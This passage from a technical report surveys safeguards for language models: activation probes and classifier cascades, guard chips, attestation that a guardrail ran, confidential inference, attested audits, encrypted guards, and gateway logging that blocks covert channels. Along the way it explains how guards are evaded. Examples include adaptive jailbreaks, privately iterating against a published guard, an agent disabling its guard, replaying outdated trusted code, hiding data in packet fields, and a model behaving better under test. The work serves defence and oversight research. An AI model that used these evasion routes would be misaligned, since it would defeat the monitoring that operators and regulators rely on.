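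The individual methods also depend on features that text lacks. Ptolemy needs a class path for each possible answer. A language model's immediate answer is the next token, and a token such as "the" appears in both harmless and harmful replies, so a typical path for "the" could not distinguish them. DetectX relies on alterations to an image adding to the brightness of its pixels, which raises the currents in the first layer. Text has no pixel brightness, and rewording a request replaces ordinary tokens with other ordinary tokens.

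The extra computation is another problem, because a language model runs once for every token of its reply, whereas an image classifier runs once per picture. Running the model a second time, as HASI does, would nearly double the arithmetic for the whole conversation. Ptolemy's overhead grew steeply between an 8-layer network and an 18-layer one, and today's language models are much deeper and wider than either.

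One idea from Ptolemy has survived, which is to treat a network's internal values as evidence about its input. AI companies now do this with language models, using software on the accelerators they already have.

### How production guards screen text

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its guard in early 2025. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) began with a written list of permitted and forbidden subjects, which they call a constitution. For instance, the constitution permits explaining high-school chemistry and forbids helping someone buy restricted chemicals. They had a language model write many thousands of example conversations, both permitted and forbidden, and used these to train two more language models as classifiers. One reads the prompt. The other reads the reply as it is being written, and estimates after each token how likely the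 complete reply is to be harmful. If the estimate crosses a threshold, the system stops the reply.

With the classifiers, the service refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts from a test set, compared with 14% without them. Running the classifiers increased the computation needed for replies by 23.7% and the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. Both increases are drawbacks for a company with many customers.

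Its successor is much cheaper because it reuses work the model has already done. As a language model processes a token, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations, which the machine normally discards. A probe is a very small classifier that reads them. In the version that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe, it calculates

p = σ(w · a + b),

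where *a* is the list of activations from all layers, *w* and *b* are values fixed in training, and σ converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1. For a medium-sized open model, this takes about 377,000 operations per token. A separate guard model with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion.

A harmful reply often begins harmlessly, but the training label covers the whole conversation, so a simple method would teach the probe to flag innocent openings. Cunningham and colleagues therefore give the most weight to the tokens that the probe scores as most likely to be harmful. They also average its scores over 16 neighbouring tokens in training, so that one odd word is not enough to flag a reply.

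In the finished system, called a cascade, the probe screened all traffic and passed about 5.5% of it to a larger classifier. This classifier read the prompt and reply together, and the system combined the two scores. Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs and paid testers to attack each one. They counted a vulnerability as serious when a single attack drew detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

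| Design | Cost relative to the older design | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompt and reply (the older design) | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

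Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final design adds roughly 1% to compute, which fits the table, since 3.5% of 23.7% is 0.8%. It also presents the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% fall from the original system's 0.38%. The improvement looks smaller in the table, where the older design had a refusal rate of only 0.073% when the researchers rebuilt it for this comparison. The security results are based on few events. Testers found one serious vulnerability in the final design in about 198,000 attempts, so its lead over the two designs above it in the table could easily be luck.

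Google DeepMind uses probes in its Gemini models to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, which are hard to judge because people who defend computers ask very similar questions. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) compares probes with full language models instructed to do the same job. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 8.6% of short attack prompts and wrongly flagged 0.3% of ordinary requests and 14% of harmless cybersecurity questions. The selected probe also missed 8.6% of the attack prompts, and wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary requests and 6.7% of the cybersecurity questions, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Using Flash only for the 8% of cases where the probe's result was uncertain gave a slightly lower overall error than using Flash alone, though the margins of error overlap, and cost about a fiftieth as much.

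Probes perform poorly on text unlike their training data. One earlier type, trained on short prompts, missed 88% of the attacks in very long prompts, whereas the redesigned probe missed 3%. The selected probe missed 42% of a set of attacks written to get past guards, and Flash missed 21%. Kramár and colleagues state that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

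Probes affect where the hardware should sit, because most of the activations they read never leave the chip and an interlock would miss them. A monitor on the accelerator handles numbers rather than words, but a probe can find evidence of harm in those numbers without turning them back into text. The monitor would need a separate probe trained for each model, and it would have to locate the right activations for each user's request.

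### A guard on its own chip

In November 2026, Exstill published a design for a chip that runs small language models beside the accelerator. Screening is one of its four intended jobs. In *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026) argue that the cost of each check affects how today's guards are designed. They report that OpenAI uses a fast classifier to pick out messages about biology and a slower reasoning model to judge them.

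Exstill's design is for a guard model that writes its verdict as text, usually 10 to 15 tokens long. A GPU is inefficient at this because it fetches all the guard's weights from external memory for every token, and the layers of software add a fixed delay of more than a millisecond. The GPU can spread this overhead over many users at once, but has little opportunity to do so when one user is waiting for a short verdict. Exstill's design builds the structure of one small model into the circuits and keeps the weights and conversations on the chip. The operator can still load new weights, and so can retrain the guard without replacing the chip.

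For a guard with 1.7 billion parameters, Manohararajah and Thangarasa estimate that a 14-token verdict would take 0.70 milliseconds. They measured 26.8 milliseconds for a model of the same size on an NVIDIA B300, a current data-centre GPU. Four checks on one long answer would take 2.8 milliseconds instead of 107. For a guard with 4 billion parameters, the corresponding times are 1.00 and 39.0 milliseconds.

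Nobody has yet manufactured the chip, so its time is an estimate from detailed models of its circuits, while the B300's time comes from a real machine. Both times cover only writing the verdict, not first reading the conversation, which may run to thousands of tokens. Exstill ran the B300 with standard software and expects that careful tuning would remove about half of the chip's advantage.

A guard can also give a score directly, without writing anything, as Anthropic's classifier for replies does. *COGNIT-Guard* (Chen, 2026) describes another such guard, built from existing parts. It has 322 million parameters and runs on a Huawei Ascend 910C, an AI accelerator already in use. It reads the prompt once and produces a probability, which takes 21.8 milliseconds on average, including the reading. Chen also tried a cascade, with a simpler classifier on an ordinary processor in front. The simpler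 classifier settled 95% of test queries without the accelerator, but it was slower than the accelerator, so the average time rose to 41.6 milliseconds. A cascade saves time only if its first stage is very fast, as a probe is.

In Exstill's own tests, its guards were about as accurate as good open ones. Its larger guard had an F1 score of 88.9 out of 100 on English prompts, and the best open guard in the comparison, Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B, scored 89.9. F1 combines the share of harmful items a guard catches with the share of its flags that are correct. Exstill's guard did better on one collection of harmless prompts that sound harmful, flagging 9.8% of them, compared with 23.8% for Qwen3Guard.

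### When two guards miss the same attack

A guard in hardware would usually work alongside one in software, and its value depends on whether it catches what the software misses. Suppose the software misses 5% of attacks and the hardware misses 20%. If their errors are independent, the share that gets past both is

0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01,

or 1%. Out of 10,000 attacks, 500 would pass the software and only 100 of those would also pass the hardware. But if the guards share their blind spots, so that every attack the software misses also passes the hardware, all 500 get through. The joint miss rate is then 5%, and the second guard has contributed nothing.

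Real pairs of guards probably fall in between. If *a* and *b* are the two miss rates and *r* is the correlation between the misses, the joint miss rate is

*ab* + *r*√(*a*(1 − *a*)*b*(1 − *b*)).

With the same miss rates, a modest correlation of 0.2 gives 2.7%, nearly three times the figure for independent errors.

A copy of the software guard running on a separate chip would miss the same attacks as the original, and a different guard trained on similar examples may miss many of them. An attacker who can keep trying will also reuse any attack that gets past both guards.

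The best evidence on how to make guards' errors differ comes from Cunningham and colleagues, who compared how their guards ranked about 7,000 exchanges from attack tests. The probe's ranking agreed less with a text classifier's than two text classifiers' rankings agreed with each other, although all three guards had learned from the same kind of data. Combining the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers. This is probably because the probe reads activations, while the classifiers read text. A designer could therefore leave the probe on the accelerator and run a text classifier on the separate device, such as one of the network cards described earlier.

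### Few attacks, many false alarms

Even a guard with independent errors can raise far more false alarms than it catches attacks, because almost everyone who uses a chatbot is harmless. Suppose a service receives 100 million requests a day, including 1,000 attacks that the existing guard has missed. The operator adds a second guard that catches 80% of the attacks it checks (its recall) and has a false-alarm rate of 0.1%.

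The new guard catches 800 of the 1,000 attacks. It also flags 0.1% of the other 99,999,000 requests, which is about 100,000. Only one flagged request in 126 is an attack. If a reviewer needs two minutes for each, reviewing them all would take about 3,400 hours a day, the work of about 420 people on eight-hour shifts. If the device blocks replies without review, 100,000 legitimate requests go unanswered each day to stop 800 attacks. For half of the flagged requests to be attacks, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.0008%, or eight in a million.

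A false-alarm rate of 0.1% is good by the standards of the published systems. Google DeepMind's selected probe wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary requests, which would mean about 700,000 false flags a day on this service. HASI's rate of 6%, respectable for a paper on images, would mean six million. Anthropic's final design flagged 0.05% of all traffic, which would mean 50,000 flags a day. To account for this problem, Kramár and colleagues set their thresholds by counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

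The operator could instead send the second guard only the requests that a probe flags as suspicious. If that is 5.5% of traffic, as at Anthropic, the guard checks 5.5 million requests and, at the same rate, raises about 5,500 false alarms. The true number would be higher, because guards most often get suspicious-looking requests wrong. Any attack the probe fails to flag would also never reach the second guard. Whether checking everything is worth 100,000 false alarms depends on the harm. An operator might accept them for help with a biological weapon, where one missed reply could matter a great deal, but hardly for insults.

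### What a separate chip changes

Fast checks help most when replies are streamed. NVIDIA's screening software, NeMo Guardrails, checks a reply in pieces of 200 tokens by default. Larger pieces mean fewer checks but a longer wait before the first words appear, according to its documentation as reported by Manohararajah and Thangarasa. If a check took about a millisecond, the service could hold back each short piece until the guard had cleared it, and the user would hardly notice.

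A fast chip would also let the operator run the stronger guard on all traffic, whereas Anthropic and Google DeepMind now reserve it for 5% to 8%. A hundred million requests a day average about 1,160 a second. Exstill's smaller design, serving twelve conversations at once, would produce about 17,000 verdicts a second, so it could check every reply several times if it can also read the conversations quickly enough.

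An error in Anthropic's own tests gives some support to the case for isolation. During trials of the first classifiers, one participant appeared to have beaten them completely. Sharma and colleagues found that the classifier had correctly flagged the reply, but the surrounding software went on sending up to 128 tokens afterwards. A separate device that releases text only once the classifier has cleared it would not depend on the serving software to stop in time, and an intruder on the host could not simply switch it off. The device's own software could contain a similar error, though, and outsiders would still need proof that the check had run.

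None of this makes the guard more accurate, as Chen's results show. The guard on the Huawei chip at first wrongly flagged 36% of harmless legal questions that contained alarming words. After training on such questions, it flagged 0.4% on the same hardware. But its accuracy on a broader safety test fell from 60% to 57%, until Chen mixed general examples back into the training, which raised it to about 65%.

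In August 2026, Anthropic similarly adjusted the classifiers that guard its Claude Fable 5 model to distinguish harmless biology questions from dangerous ones more accurately. *Anthropic优化Claude Fable 5模型生物安全机制，减少85%误拦截* (2026), from the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网), reports that biology questions triggered a downgraded service 85% less often in Anthropic's tests. The model still restricts professional biology research and drug development. A guard on Exstill's chip could receive such an update as new weights, but the chip would have to check where they came from, as a network card must with new firmware.

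## How can hardware prove that a safeguard ran?

A user can't tell from a reply whether a guard checked it, even if the company promises that a guard screens every reply. Remote attestation can provide evidence that the guard checked a particular reply, as long as the guard runs inside a TEE and anyone can read its code.

Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, worked this out for agents that strangers run, such as a bot on a messaging service. The user wants evidence that the bot's developer ran the advertised guard, and the developer wants to keep the agent's instructions secret. The solution is an open-source wrapper program that contains the guard and handles all of the agent's messages. It works as follows:

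1. The TEE loads the wrapper, including the guard and its settings, and hashes it. This hash is the measurement, *m*.
2. The developer loads the private agent into the running wrapper. The measurement does not cover the agent, so the agent can stay secret.
3. A user sends a request, *x*. The wrapper passes it to the agent and applies the guard to what goes in and what comes out, which produces the reply, *r*.
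4. The wrapper hashes the request and the reply together, *d* = Hash(*x*, *r*), and gives *d* to the TEE.
5. The TEE signs a document containing *m* and *d* with a key that the developer cannot obtain.
6. The user checks the signature against the TEE maker's published certificate, compares *m* with the hash of the published wrapper, and hashes the request and reply to compare the result with *d*.

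The signature rules out a forged document, and the match with *m* shows that the published wrapper was running. Anyone can read in the wrapper's code that it hashes a reply only after applying the guard, so a match with *d* means the guard checked this particular reply. If the wrapper were secret, a match with *m* would show only that the same unknown program was running as before.

### Testing the proof on a real agent

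Jin and colleagues built the system around OpenClaw, an open-source agent that plans tasks, uses tools and answers messages, with GPT-5.1 as its main model. They ran it on a rented Amazon server in a Nitro Enclave, Amazon's version of a TEE. Inside the enclave, OpenClaw could reach only one model service, a local relay that applied the guard to every input, tool call and output. They turned off streaming to simplify screening. In their demonstration on Telegram, a user asks whether to put $20,000 of savings into a newly launched crypto token and tells the bot to attest its answer. The bot advises against the investment and supplies the proof.

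They then simulated tampering by changing a line of the guard's code in 10 trials, a random byte of the signed document in 100, and the reply in another 100. The user's checks detected the change every time. Hashes and signatures should detect such changes if the programmers have made no mistakes, so the trials mainly test the implementation. The trials did not include attacks on the enclave itself or attempts to fool the guard.

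The enclave slowed the agent by 25% to 38% because data had to pass through extra encryption and network relays. The tests used two guards: Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier with 8 billion parameters, and Loki, which checks factual claims by searching the web.

| Task | In the enclave | Ordinary server | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening with Llama Guard 3 | 0.55 s | 0.42 s | 29.7% |
| Writing the reply (same test) | 2.83 s | 2.05 s | 38.0% |
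| Checking facts with Loki | 20.4 s | 16.0 s | 27.8% |
| Writing the reply (same test) | 2.41 s | 1.93 s | 24.8% |

Times varied widely between requests, so the percentages are rough. Producing an attestation took another 98 milliseconds, and the user needed 5 milliseconds to check it. The server cost 19.2 cents an hour, or about $138 a month, which is 18.5 times as much as the small server that would otherwise have been enough for OpenClaw, at about $7.50 a month. A hobbyist might notice the difference, though a company hardly would. The price is higher mainly because an enclave must hold its entire operating system and software in memory.

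The wrapper called both the main model and the guard's model through outside services, so neither ran in the enclave. It reached Llama Guard through OpenRouter, which forwards requests to various model hosts. The attestation therefore proves that the wrapper sent the text out for screening and acted on the verdict, but not what produced the verdict. A host could substitute a cheaper classifier, or mark everything as safe, and the user's checks would still succeed. The wrapper can verify that it has reached the genuine OpenRouter, but Jin and colleagues leave users to decide whether to trust the service.

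The demonstration also doesn't link the reply to the question. The Telegram bot requests its attestation as a tool call, and this version hashes only the reply. A dishonest developer could take an attested "Yes, that is safe" and present it as the answer to a different question. Hashing both the question and the reply, as in the general design, prevents this.

### A valid proof for a harmful reply

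On ToxicChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, Llama Guard had a recall of 0.54 on unsafe content, so it missed 46 of every 100 unsafe items. Any of those could have gone to the user with a valid attestation. Its precision was 0.59, so about four in ten of its flags were mistaken. Jin and colleagues warn developers not to advertise the system as a proof of safety.

Publishing the guard also makes it easier to beat. A malicious developer can download a copy and try different wordings in private until a harmful reply passes. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that gets false advice past its guard and then shows customers the proof that the guard ran. The private agent might also switch the guard off if it can run commands inside the enclave. Jin and colleagues suggest letting developers load only text instructions, and they want users to insist on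 guards that researchers have tested and recommend.

This kind of attestation is also useful only to someone who wants the guard to work. A person asking for a nerve-agent recipe will accept a reply without a proof, and nobody can learn anything about unattested replies from the attested ones. To protect third parties, someone other than the user must check that every reply carries an attestation, or the operator must be unable to run the model without the guard.

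### Locking the model until the guard is in place

An operator can't run a model whose weights it can't decrypt. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes a system that keeps the weights encrypted everywhere except inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). When the TEE starts, it creates a temporary key pair and sends the public key, in a signed attestation, to a key server. If the server confirms that the TEE is running an approved program, it uses that public key to encrypt the key to the weights, so that only this TEE can read it.

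The report is about keeping weights and user data secret, but the same method could enforce a safeguard. If the only approved program includes the safeguard, an operator who removes the safeguard changes the program's hash, and the key server does not release the key.

Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*, a post that accompanied the report, comes close to this idea. Anthropic was working on a small trusted program, the loader, that sits in front of the accelerator, decrypts data for it and encrypts the results. The rest of the serving software can change often without affecting security, because it never handles decrypted data. The loader accepts only code that several engineers have reviewed. Anthropic says it might one day also require a signature from a safety classifier before the model runs. A request that skipped the classifier would then have no signature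 and get no answer, even if an intruder controlled the serving software. Anthropic describes this as early research and says it is too soon to predict what features will result.

The protection depends on who runs the key server. If the model's developer runs it, the system is protected against intruders and outside hosts, but the developer can still approve a program without a safeguard. Anthropic says it is exploring arrangements in which other parties check the code and run their own key servers.

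The list of approved programs also needs updating. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an attack in which somebody starts an old, flawed version of the trusted program that the key server still accepts. A guard with a known jailbreak creates a similar problem, since its hash still matches the list after the jailbreak becomes public. The key server has to stop accepting that guard once a better version is available.

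### Bringing the accelerator inside the enclave

An ordinary processor is too slow for large models, so the protected area has to include an accelerator. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes how this works on NVIDIA's hardware. Secure boot limits the GPU to firmware that NVIDIA has signed. The host needs a processor that can isolate a virtual machine, using Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV. The virtual machine and the GPU then act together as one trusted execution environment (TEE).

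The virtual machine and the GPU exchange data across the PCIe connection, where somebody might intercept it. In the older method, the virtual machine encrypts the data and puts it in a shared area of memory called a bounce buffer. The GPU copies the data into its own protected memory and decrypts it there. Other programs on the host can also read the buffer, but they find only ciphertext. In the newer method, the hardware encrypts the PCIe connection itself and the GPU exchanges data directly with the virtual machine's memory, which removes the extra copying. The CPU, the GPU and any switch between them have to support this.

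An attestation from the GPU alone would provide no evidence about a guard, because it covers the GPU's firmware and security settings, while the guard is part of the serving software in the virtual machine. A verifier therefore needs evidence from both the processor and the GPU. According to the documentation for Intel's attestation service, the preferred method is to collect both together. Intel checks the processor's evidence, forwards the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA for checking, and issues a single signed result.

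If the software loads a guard's weights after the first measurement, that measurement doesn't cover them, so the measured program has to hash the weights itself and stop if the hash is wrong. The same applies to a probe. Somebody could replace its weights with zeros without changing its program, and it would then give every reply the same score.

Some accelerators have no trusted execution environment (TEE). Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest attaching such a chip to the processor's TEE and blocking all other software from using the chip. They acknowledge that this isn't completely secure, because data travels to the accelerator unencrypted. Anthropic designed its loader for this situation and planned to rely on its cloud providers for physical security in the meantime.

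Outsiders also need a way to connect the measured hash with code they can read. Whoever compiles the published source could add something first, so Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a reproducible build, which produces exactly the same file no matter who runs it. Each party can then compile the source and compare the resulting hash with the measured one. Every step has to be reproducible, including packaging the finished program with its operating system, and the outside libraries in the package need auditing too.

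### What customers can get now

The hardware is widely available. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists support on its Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin platforms. Google Cloud rents out virtual machines with confidential GPUs. According to *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026), those with Blackwell GPUs were in preview in June, while Hopper GPUs were already generally available in Confidential Space, a service that lets several parties combine data without showing it to each other or to Google. Google also released software that encrypts a prompt on the user's device so that only an attested server can decrypt it. A customer could use these products to run an open-weight model with a guard, and let its own users check both.

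Apple uses a similar approach on a larger scale to protect privacy. In *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) report that Apple's Private Cloud Compute, the service behind some AI features on its devices, now also runs on Google's servers. There, it uses Intel's TDX and confidential Blackwell GPUs, and the host software is open source so that outsiders can inspect it.

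In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) examined documentation from May 2026 for the model services of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Vertex AI and Amazon Bedrock. None of them offered customers attested inference, even though Google and Amazon sell TEEs as separate products. Ansari expects it to be feasible within two to three years. Because the technology already exists, Ansari attributes the delay to the companies' product decisions.

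The Canadian company Cohere goes further with Model Vault Encrypted, which sends a certificate covering the processor, the GPU and the software with every reply, according to its *Remote Attestation*. A program on the customer's side checks the evidence before sending anything, and won't connect if the measurements don't match an approved list. Cohere publishes each version of the list with a signature, and for one of its two types of processor the customer's program also checks the release against a public log. The service is in beta, according to Cohere's *Frequently Asked Questions About Model Vault Encrypted*. Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, reported in September that the company planned to open-source the full serving software so that independent auditors could confirm that it doesn't log or leak data.

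Cohere advertises that even its own staff cannot read customers' data. Staff therefore can't check conversations for abuse, so any guard has to run inside the TEE. The measurements would cover such a guard as part of the serving software, but Cohere's documentation does not describe one.

### Tying a model to the audit it passed

A user may know which guard or model ran without knowing whether it is any good. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes attaching a test result to the model's hash. The proposed system also works when the model's owner won't share the weights and the auditor won't share the test questions because the owner could train the model on them.

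The procedure has three stages:

1. The owner may first compress the model so that it fits in a TEE. The TEE does the compression and signs a statement linking the hash of the original to the hash of the smaller version.
2. The owner and the auditor each check the TEE's attestation, then send it the encrypted weights and the encrypted test. The TEE runs the test and signs a statement linking the hashes of the model, the test code and the questions to a single overall score. A public log stores the statement.
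3. To serve users, a TEE fetches the statement from the log, loads the model, and stops if the model's hash is wrong. With each reply, it signs a statement that links the model, its score, the prompt and the reply.

A user who gets a harmful reply can take the last statement to a regulator and prove that a model with a passing score produced the reply. Schnabl and colleagues extend the idea to self-driving cars, whose operator could show after an accident that the audited model was driving. The procedure also catches accidental errors, such as deploying the wrong version of a model.

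An attested audit would also help with guards that have to stay secret. Proof-of-Guardrail needs a public guard because the user has to be able to read what ran. With an attested audit, a company could keep its guard's weights private and publish only their hash and a score on a hidden set of attacks, so attackers would have no copy to practise on. But the score depends on the quality of the test, and a fixed test goes out of date when new jailbreaks appear. A hash also cannot rule out a model that recognises a test and behaves better during it.

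The prototype served Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, from a Nitro Enclave. Nitro Enclaves can't use a GPU, so the model ran on an ordinary processor with its weights compressed to 4 bits each. It produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on a GPU, so a 200-token reply would take almost two minutes. In the enclave, 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, about 48 times the 12 cents they cost on a GPU. The paper's introduction gives 21.7 times, but according to its detailed results, that figure is for a processor without an enclave. Schnabl and colleagues expect the overhead to fall to about five times with confidential GPUs.

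A compressed model can score differently from the full one. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, the compressed model got 51.4% of the questions right and the full model got 58.9%. Their rates of toxic replies were close, at 2.4% and 2.6%. Schnabl and colleagues would let an owner audit the compressed model and serve the full one, arguing that the compressed model is a valid approximation. The signed link between them proves where the compressed model came from but not that the two behave alike, so a rare dangerous behaviour could be present in one and missing from the other.

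Users also have to trust the maker of the TEE, in this case Amazon. The parties can repeat the audit on TEEs from several makers, so each user can rely on whichever one they trust. However, every additional TEE also receives the secret weights and questions, so breaking into any one would expose both.

### Screening text that stays encrypted

All of these systems decrypt the user's text somewhere inside a chip. Homomorphic encryption avoids this by letting a server add and multiply encrypted numbers. The result is also encrypted, and only the holder of the key can read it. A user can encrypt a prompt, have a language model process the encrypted text, and decrypt the reply. Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged in 2025 that the method was too immature for the scale and speed that AI services need, but researchers have since run models with 8 billion parameters this way.

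Such a service can't see a jailbreak either. Min, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *HE-Guardrail*, therefore run the guard on the encrypted data as well. The guard's verdict, *g*, is close to 1 for a safe request and close to 0 for a harmful one, and it stays encrypted too. The server can't read the verdict and decide what to send, so it has to combine the model's reply, *Y*, and a prepared refusal, *R*, arithmetically:

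*Z* = *gY* + (1 − *g*)*R* + noise.

If *g* is 1, the user receives the reply, and if *g* is 0, the refusal. But encrypted arithmetic is slightly inexact, so *g* might come out as 0.01 instead of 0. In a vocabulary of four tokens, the forbidden reply could be the first token, (1, 0, 0, 0), and the refusal the fourth, (0, 0, 0, 1). The user would then decrypt (0.01, 0, 0, 0.99). The largest number marks the refusal, but the 0.01 reveals the forbidden token. To hide it, Min and colleagues add random noise, which might turn the result into (0.13, −0.08, 0.15, 0.94). The refusal is still obvious, but the forbidden token no longer stands out. The noise shrinks to almost nothing when *g* is close to 1, so it doesn't disturb permitted replies.

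Three guards were tested with Llama-3-8B on 2,215 attacks. The encrypted guards made the same decision as their ordinary versions 99.7% of the time, so encryption did little harm to accuracy, but the guards were weak even without encryption.

| Guard | What it examines | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless prompts refused | Extra GPU memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 11.0% | – | – |
| Llama Guard 3 | The prompt | 7.1% | 1.83% | about 140 GiB |
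| JBShield | The model's activations | 11.0% | 0.06% | about 5 GiB |
| GradSafe | How the model's parameters would change if it were trained to comply | 10.8% | 0.17% | about 110 GiB |

Llama Guard was the only guard that made much difference, and it needed a second H200, a data-centre GPU with 141 gigabytes of memory. Min and colleagues also found a way to process the main model and Llama Guard together in the same encrypted data. This takes no extra memory but halves the number of requests the server can handle at once, from 16 to 8. None of the guards delayed the reply, because writing under encryption is so slow that each guard finished while the model was still producing its 200 tokens. JBShield, which needed the fewest resources, stopped none of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

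Unlike an attested guard, HE-Guardrail does not require trusting a chip with the user's text, but it cannot prove that the guard ran. Min and colleagues assume that the server follows the agreed procedure. A dishonest operator could skip the guard and return the model's reply directly, and the user could not tell from the decrypted text. The operator also never learns the guard's verdict, so it cannot close the account of someone who repeatedly attacks the model. Attacks spread over several messages were the hardest to stop. Llama Guard reduced their success rate only from 16.3% to 16.2%, and staff could not read the conversations afterwards to investigate.

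## How can all traffic be logged without exposing it?

An attestation can show that a guard screened a reply, but it doesn't preserve the reply. If the guard missed something, investigators need a record of what the model wrote. A verifier who suspects undeclared work needs a record of all the data that left the data center. A readable record would contain millions of private conversations and many of the operator's trade secrets, so few operators would let an outsider hold it.

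The Secure Gateway Device, a design that Cankaya and colleagues published in April 2026, sits on the cables between the data centre and the outside world and hashes everything that passes. An outside verifier stores the hashes and the operator stores the text. The verifier can later pick any hash and demand the text behind it. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), this makes it much harder for an operator to get the results of forbidden work out of the data centre. An earlier protocol in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* would have recorded random samples of the data entering and leaving each accelerator or server. The outer boundary carries far less data, so a device there can hash all of it.

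### From the server to the verifier

The front-end gateway decrypts users' questions on the way in and encrypts the model's replies on the way out, so traffic between the gateway and the model server is plain text. The Secure Gateway Device captures it there. *Research Note*, Cankaya's feasibility study of such taps, adds that many companies decrypt traffic at a separate site closer to the user, in which case everything at the data centre's boundary is already readable. An operator that encrypts its internal links could give the keys to the auditing facility once the sessions have expired. This fails if the keys exist only inside a TEE, because even the operator can't recover the text.

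The packets first enter an active warden, a device that overwrites the fields a server can set freely, so that they cannot carry hidden messages. These fields include the port number the server picks for a connection and the number from which it starts counting the bytes it sends. An auditor can check the text of a reply later by running the model again, but the model does not determine these fields, so a dishonest operator could otherwise use them to send information out. The warden sets padding to zero and replaces the other free fields with random values.

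The warden also has to store each replacement, or the connection would break. Say a server starts counting at 1,000 and the warden substitutes 8,500. For the rest of that connection, the warden must add 7,500 to every outgoing sequence number and subtract 7,500 from every incoming acknowledgement number. Its record of each connection takes about 200 bytes.

The warden then holds the packets in a buffer, for 10 milliseconds in the published example, and sends them on at the link's full speed. This hides when the server sent each packet. Users would barely notice the delay, because a typical model takes 10 to 100 milliseconds to write a token. The warden also converts the incoming light into an electrical signal and produces new light from it, which removes any pattern in the original beam.

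A separate processor hashes the payloads in batches of packets. It ignores the headers because operators rarely keep them, and nobody could reproduce a hash that included missing header values. Amodo's *Network Traffic Hashing* describes a similar device behind a network tap and lists alternatives, which range from hashing every packet whole to taking packets apart and reconstructing the data stream. Cankaya estimates that covering the headers too would roughly triple the verifier's storage.

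Only the hashes travel to the verifier, over a dedicated fibre. The hashes carry no timestamps in *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, Cankaya's later working draft of a full verification system, because the last digits of a very precise time could hide information. Instead, each party records when each hash arrives.

The operator needs an index to find the text behind each hash. Suppose each hash covers 150 packets of one token each, and the model writes a 120-token reply followed by a 70-token reply. The first hash covers all of the first reply and 30 tokens of the second, and the next hash begins with the remaining 40. If the verifier picks the first hash, the operator looks up both conversations and sends them to a secure facility, which rebuilds the 150 packets and hashes them. If the new hash matches the original, the operator has supplied the right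 text, and the facility can then replay the requests to check which model wrote it.

Since the device doesn't judge content, it would hash instructions for a weapon like any other payload and let them through to the user.

### Checking a device that neither side trusts

The verifier's hash processor could smuggle out customers' text, and the operator's equipment could let hidden messages through, so each side has reason to distrust the other's hardware. A chip that both sides trusted would solve this, but rival states have no supply chain that could produce one. Cankaya and colleagues instead let each side watch the other's processors.

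Passive optical splitters can copy the traffic for logging. FOA's *Testing Fiber Optic Couplers, Splitters Or Other Passive Devices* defines them as devices that split or combine signals in optical fibres. The simplest kind is two strands of glass fused together so that some of the light in one leaks into the other. It contains no transistors or software, and an inspector can examine it under a microscope. Network engineers already buy splitters for monitoring. Corning's *EDGE8® Solutions TAP Module*, a manufacturer's brochure, advertises splitters that need no power or configuration and copy all traffic without delaying it. Optical isolators, which pass light in only one direction, can keep whoever is monitoring the traffic from sending anything back.

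| Part of the device | Who relies on it | How the other party checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Hash processor | Verifier | The operator gets a copy of every hash and recomputes it from its own copy of the traffic |
| Stage that evens out the timing of the hashes | Operator | The verifier's processor gets a copy of what leaves this stage and compares it with what it sent |
| Active warden | Neither has to trust it | Both get copies of the traffic leaving the warden and check the replaced fields |

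To check the warden, both parties must know which random numbers it should use, but neither may choose them. If the operator chose them, it could hide a message in them. If the verifier could predict them, it might hijack the operator's connections, because an attacker who knows the sequence numbers can insert false data.

The operator and the verifier can generate a random number together using a coin-flip protocol. Each party's device picks a number and sends the other a hash of it. Once both hashes have arrived, the devices reveal their numbers, and each checks that the other's number matches its hash. They then compare the two numbers digit by digit in binary, writing a 1 where the digits differ and a 0 where they match. If the operator's device picked 1011 and the verifier's picked 0110, the result is 1101. Neither side can steer the result, because each commits to its number before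 seeing the other's, and the result is random as long as at least one side picked its number randomly. In practice, the numbers must be much longer, because either side could discover a four-digit binary number by hashing all sixteen possibilities.

The devices prepare these numbers in bulk, and the warden uses them in strict order. This avoids a delay for each packet and lets both sides know which value should appear next. Because each party's device holds the numbers before they are used, it must have no way to pass them to its owner.

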